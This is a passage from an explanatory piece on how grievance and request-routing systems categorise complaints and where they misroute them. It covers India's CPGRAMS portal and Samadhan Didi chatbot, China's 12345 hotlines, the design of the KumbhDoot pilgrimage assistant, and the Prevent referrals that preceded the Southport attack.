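On the ordinary form, the citizen chooses a category. Each category is assigned to a grievance officer, and rule-based software sends the complaint to that officer, a job clerks used to do by hand. On 30 May 2026, the government launched a voice chatbot called Samadhan Didi that chooses the category for the citizen. According to PIB's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, a citizen explains the problem aloud and the chatbot picks the ministry, department, category and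 sub-category, asking further questions if it needs to. The chatbot is the only AI used in the sorting, according to Outlook Money's *CPGRAMS Grievance Redressal* (2026).

The portal also refuses some complaints even if they are clear. It does not take up freedom-of-information matters, cases before a court, religious matters or government employees' complaints about their own jobs.

DARPG publishes how many grievances each ministry receives under "Others". The table gives six examples, with May shares calculated from the scores in DARPG's report for that month.

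| Ministry or body | Grievances, June 2026 | Under "Others" | Share in June | Share in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 7,461 | 1,917 | 26% | 27% |
| Health and Family Welfare | 5,561 | 1,180 | 21% | 21% |
| Cooperation | 888 | 177 | 20% | 22% |
| Staff Selection Commission | 1,214 | 192 | 16% | 25% |
| Banking | 11,248 | 856 | 8% | 8% |
| Labour and Employment | 25,095 | 75 | 0.3% | Under 1% |

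Across the 42 larger bodies in the June report, 5,773 of 153,025 grievances (3.8%) were under "Others". Railways and Health received 9% of the grievances but more than half of those under "Others", so these two ministries' category lists may not fit the grievances they receive well.

Most shares hardly changed in June, the chatbot's first full month. This is weak evidence about the chatbot because the figures combine its complaints with those from the ordinary form. The Staff Selection Commission's share fell sharply, but its grievances rose from 407 to 1,214, so a wave of similar complaints that fit an existing category could explain the change.

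A low share is also hard to interpret. The labour ministry's 0.3% may mean that its categories cover nearly everything, or that people with unusual problems choose the nearest one.

The government gives ministries a reason to keep the share of grievances under "Others" low. DARPG ranks them every month on eleven measures, one of which is 100 minus the percentage of grievances in that category and counts for 6% of the total score. If the railways had received no such grievances in May, their score would have risen from 0.530 to about 0.546, lifting them from 36th to 34th of the 40 ministries in their group. A ministry can improve by adding the categories that people need, which is presumably what DARPG wants. It could also get full marks on this measure by deleting "Others" from its menu, which would force people to file every complaint under one of the remaining categories, even if none fit.

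The incentive is small compared with the 20% weight on resolving grievances within 21 days. That weight may matter more for a misrouted complaint, since an officer under time pressure can close it without solving the problem. The government plans to use AI in the portal's next version to find complaints that officers closed by transferring them or without an effective resolution. Counting these complaints would measure misrouting better than the "Others" category does.

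As a safeguard, the CPGRAMS guidelines for officers call for a senior officer in each ministry to review the portal's categories every six months. By comparison, the CFPB took six years to replace its 2017 list. The six-monthly reviews can still miss a new problem if they cover only the categories and not the complaints under "Others".

NIC's *Sewa Setu Grievance Management Framework* describes the Indian government technology agency's system for handling complaints in the state of Assam. A trained RoBERTa model infers what each complaint is about. The software then resolves payment problems without staff, monitors complaints about delays and opens tickets for technical faults. A complaint that an official demanded a bribe fits none of these categories, so its outcome depends on whether the software can send it to a person.

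### China's 12345 hotlines

Chinese cities take non-emergency requests through the 12345 hotline. Operators, assisted by software in some cities, turn each call into a work order and send it to a department or district. An office that thinks the order is another office's responsibility can ask to return it.

Returned orders can reveal forced fits that a count of "Other" misses, because the receiving office has read the request and objected. But offices also return orders they do not want. Beijing ranks its districts and agencies on how many requests they resolve and how satisfied callers are, which gives them a reason to return difficult work. An analyst using returns to measure misrouting should check where each order finally went. If it came back to the first office, the original routing was probably right.

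Categories can also be too broad. *What has been Revealed by Urban Grid Data of Shanghai* (2018) examined complaints to Shanghai's urban grid, a scheme for managing local problems, and found that most fell into a few categories. It warned that such broad categories make it hard for staff to find the right government division quickly, and that some problems came up repeatedly while staff were trying to solve them. Its remedy was to cluster the complaints into narrower categories and have specialists refine them. Neither a residual count nor a novelty detector would find this problem, because a complaint in an overly broad category still fits that category.

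### KumbhDoot, a public assistant with 26 intents

The Kumbh Mela is a Hindu pilgrimage that brings tens of millions of people to one area within a few weeks. *KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for the event at Nashik, India. It answers routine questions about bathing dates or hospitals, but some messages will concern lost children or dangerous crowds. Sakalkar and colleagues have not yet run a controlled evaluation, so the design shows which errors are possible but not how common they would be.

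A program, with no person involved, handles each message in this order:

1. It turns the message into a vector and looks for a similar question that it has already answered. If the similarity passes a threshold, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it corrects common spelling and speech-recognition errors and checks the message against a list of emergency phrases. A match triggers fixed emergency guidance.
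3. It compares the message with about 520 example questions in English, Hindi and Marathi. Each example has one of 26 intents, and the message gets the intent of the nearest one.
4. The intent determines which domain's approved records the program searches, such as travel, food or safety.
5. If the request is simple, needs no live information and matches the records well, a program formats them into an answer. Otherwise, a language model writes one using only those records.

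A request that resembles none of the examples still gets one of the 26 intents, because the third step of the published procedure has no minimum similarity score for a match. The program does save the score.

Suppose a pilgrim writes "a man has been behind me since this morning", which contains no phrase on the emergency list. The nearest example might be a question about walking routes, with a similarity of only 0.4. The program would then search the travel records, find only poor matches, and pass the message to the language model with no other records. The advice about where to find the police is filed under safety, so the model never receives it. Escalating to a more capable system does not help here because the program has already forced the message into the travel category, which limits the records that system receives.

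The emergency check runs before the system chooses an intent, as designed, but after it searches for stored answers, which creates another risk. A parent who writes "My son is missing near Ramkund ghat" could get directions to the riverbank if the message's vector is close enough to that of "Where is Ramkund ghat?", which contains the same place name. A high similarity threshold makes this less likely. Running the emergency check first would remove the risk for any message that contains a listed phrase, and would add almost no processing.

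Sakalkar and colleagues call the emergency path the most serious limitation of their design. They expect a list of phrases to miss indirect wording, mixed languages and speech-recognition errors, and to raise false alarms. A working system would need, among other things, a permanent emergency button, direct telephone lines, a human operator to take over and a safe default whenever confidence is low. They acknowledge that the program must deflect or escalate questions that its records do not cover, and that someone still has to set the thresholds for doing so.

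An operator can easily add a domain, mostly by loading a new set of approved records and registering it, but it is harder to notice that one is needed. The organisers want summaries of emerging concerns, but if those summaries count intents, a wave of reports about stalking could appear as an increase in questions about routes. Staff could look for new concerns by reading the day's hundred messages with the lowest similarity scores, which the program already saves.

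### The Prevent referrals before the Southport attack

People made every sorting decision in this case, without AI. Prevent is the British programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Teachers and others refer someone they are worried about, and counter-terrorism police assess the referral and either close it or pass it to Channel, a panel of local agencies that offers voluntary support.

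A school in Lancashire referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times, in December 2019, February 2021 and April 2021, when he was 13 or 14. The concerns included his searches for school shootings, his posts about Muammar Gaddafi and his reading about the London Bridge attack. Police closed each referral without sending it to Channel. In July 2024, aged 17, he murdered three girls and wounded ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport.

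The Prevent Learning Review, which the government published in February 2025, concluded that police had closed the three referrals too early. It found that they had given too much weight to the lack of a clear ideology and too little to his vulnerability, his interest in mass violence and the repeated referrals. It also found enough cause for concern to keep the case open. In July 2025 Lord Anderson, the interim Prevent commissioner, recommended in *Lessons for Prevent* that the programme accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence even if they have no clear ideology.

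Neither review concluded that Channel would have prevented the attack. Channel support is voluntary, and the attack came more than three years after the last referral. The reviews did not find that a computer or form had misclassified the attacker.

The programme had a category for unclear cases. In the year to March 2021, which included the February referral, the Home Office recorded about half of the 4,915 referrals as having a "mixed, unstable or unclear" ideology. Referrals in this category made up only 30% of the cases that Channel adopted.

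| Recorded concern, year to March 2021 | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, unstable or unclear ideology | 2,522 | 205 | 8% |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,229 | 317 | 26% |
| Islamist | 1,064 | 154 | 14% |

The lower rate is not necessarily a fault, since many people in the first group may have needed a doctor or a social worker more than a counter-terrorism programme. But giving reports their own category in the statistics does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. A system can accurately record a case as unclear and then close it for that reason, whereas under the ambulance protocol uncertainty about a patient is a reason to send help.

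Closing each referral separately also hid the pattern. A boy who looks up a school shooting once may be curious about the news, but three referrals in 16 months are evidence in themselves. An intake system can count earlier reports about the same person, company or product, whatever their category, and send the case to a senior reader when the count rises.

### From one case to a rate

Investigators choose cases by their outcomes. The Southport reviews exist because a boy went on to kill after police had closed referrals about him, and Hogan's call became public after she died. A misfiled request rarely gets a review if it causes no harm or the person harmed does not complain. Even a hundred reviewed cases could therefore show how failures happen but not how often.

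In the year to March 2021, about 2,300 referrals with an unclear ideology did not become Channel cases. Terrorist attacks are rare, so almost none of those people can have gone on to commit one. The reviews explain how police closed one dangerous case because they paid too much attention to ideology. Only a follow-up of the other referrals could show how many people with serious problems the same approach turned away, or how many it rightly left alone.

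Seattle could obtain such a rate for its nurse line by having clinicians take a random sample of transferred calls and check what each patient turned out to have. The sample would include calls the dispatcher transferred without a prompt, to show whether prompted transfers were wrong more often. If the clinicians also marked the calls that had puzzled the dispatcher, the city would have its first evidence about unusual calls.
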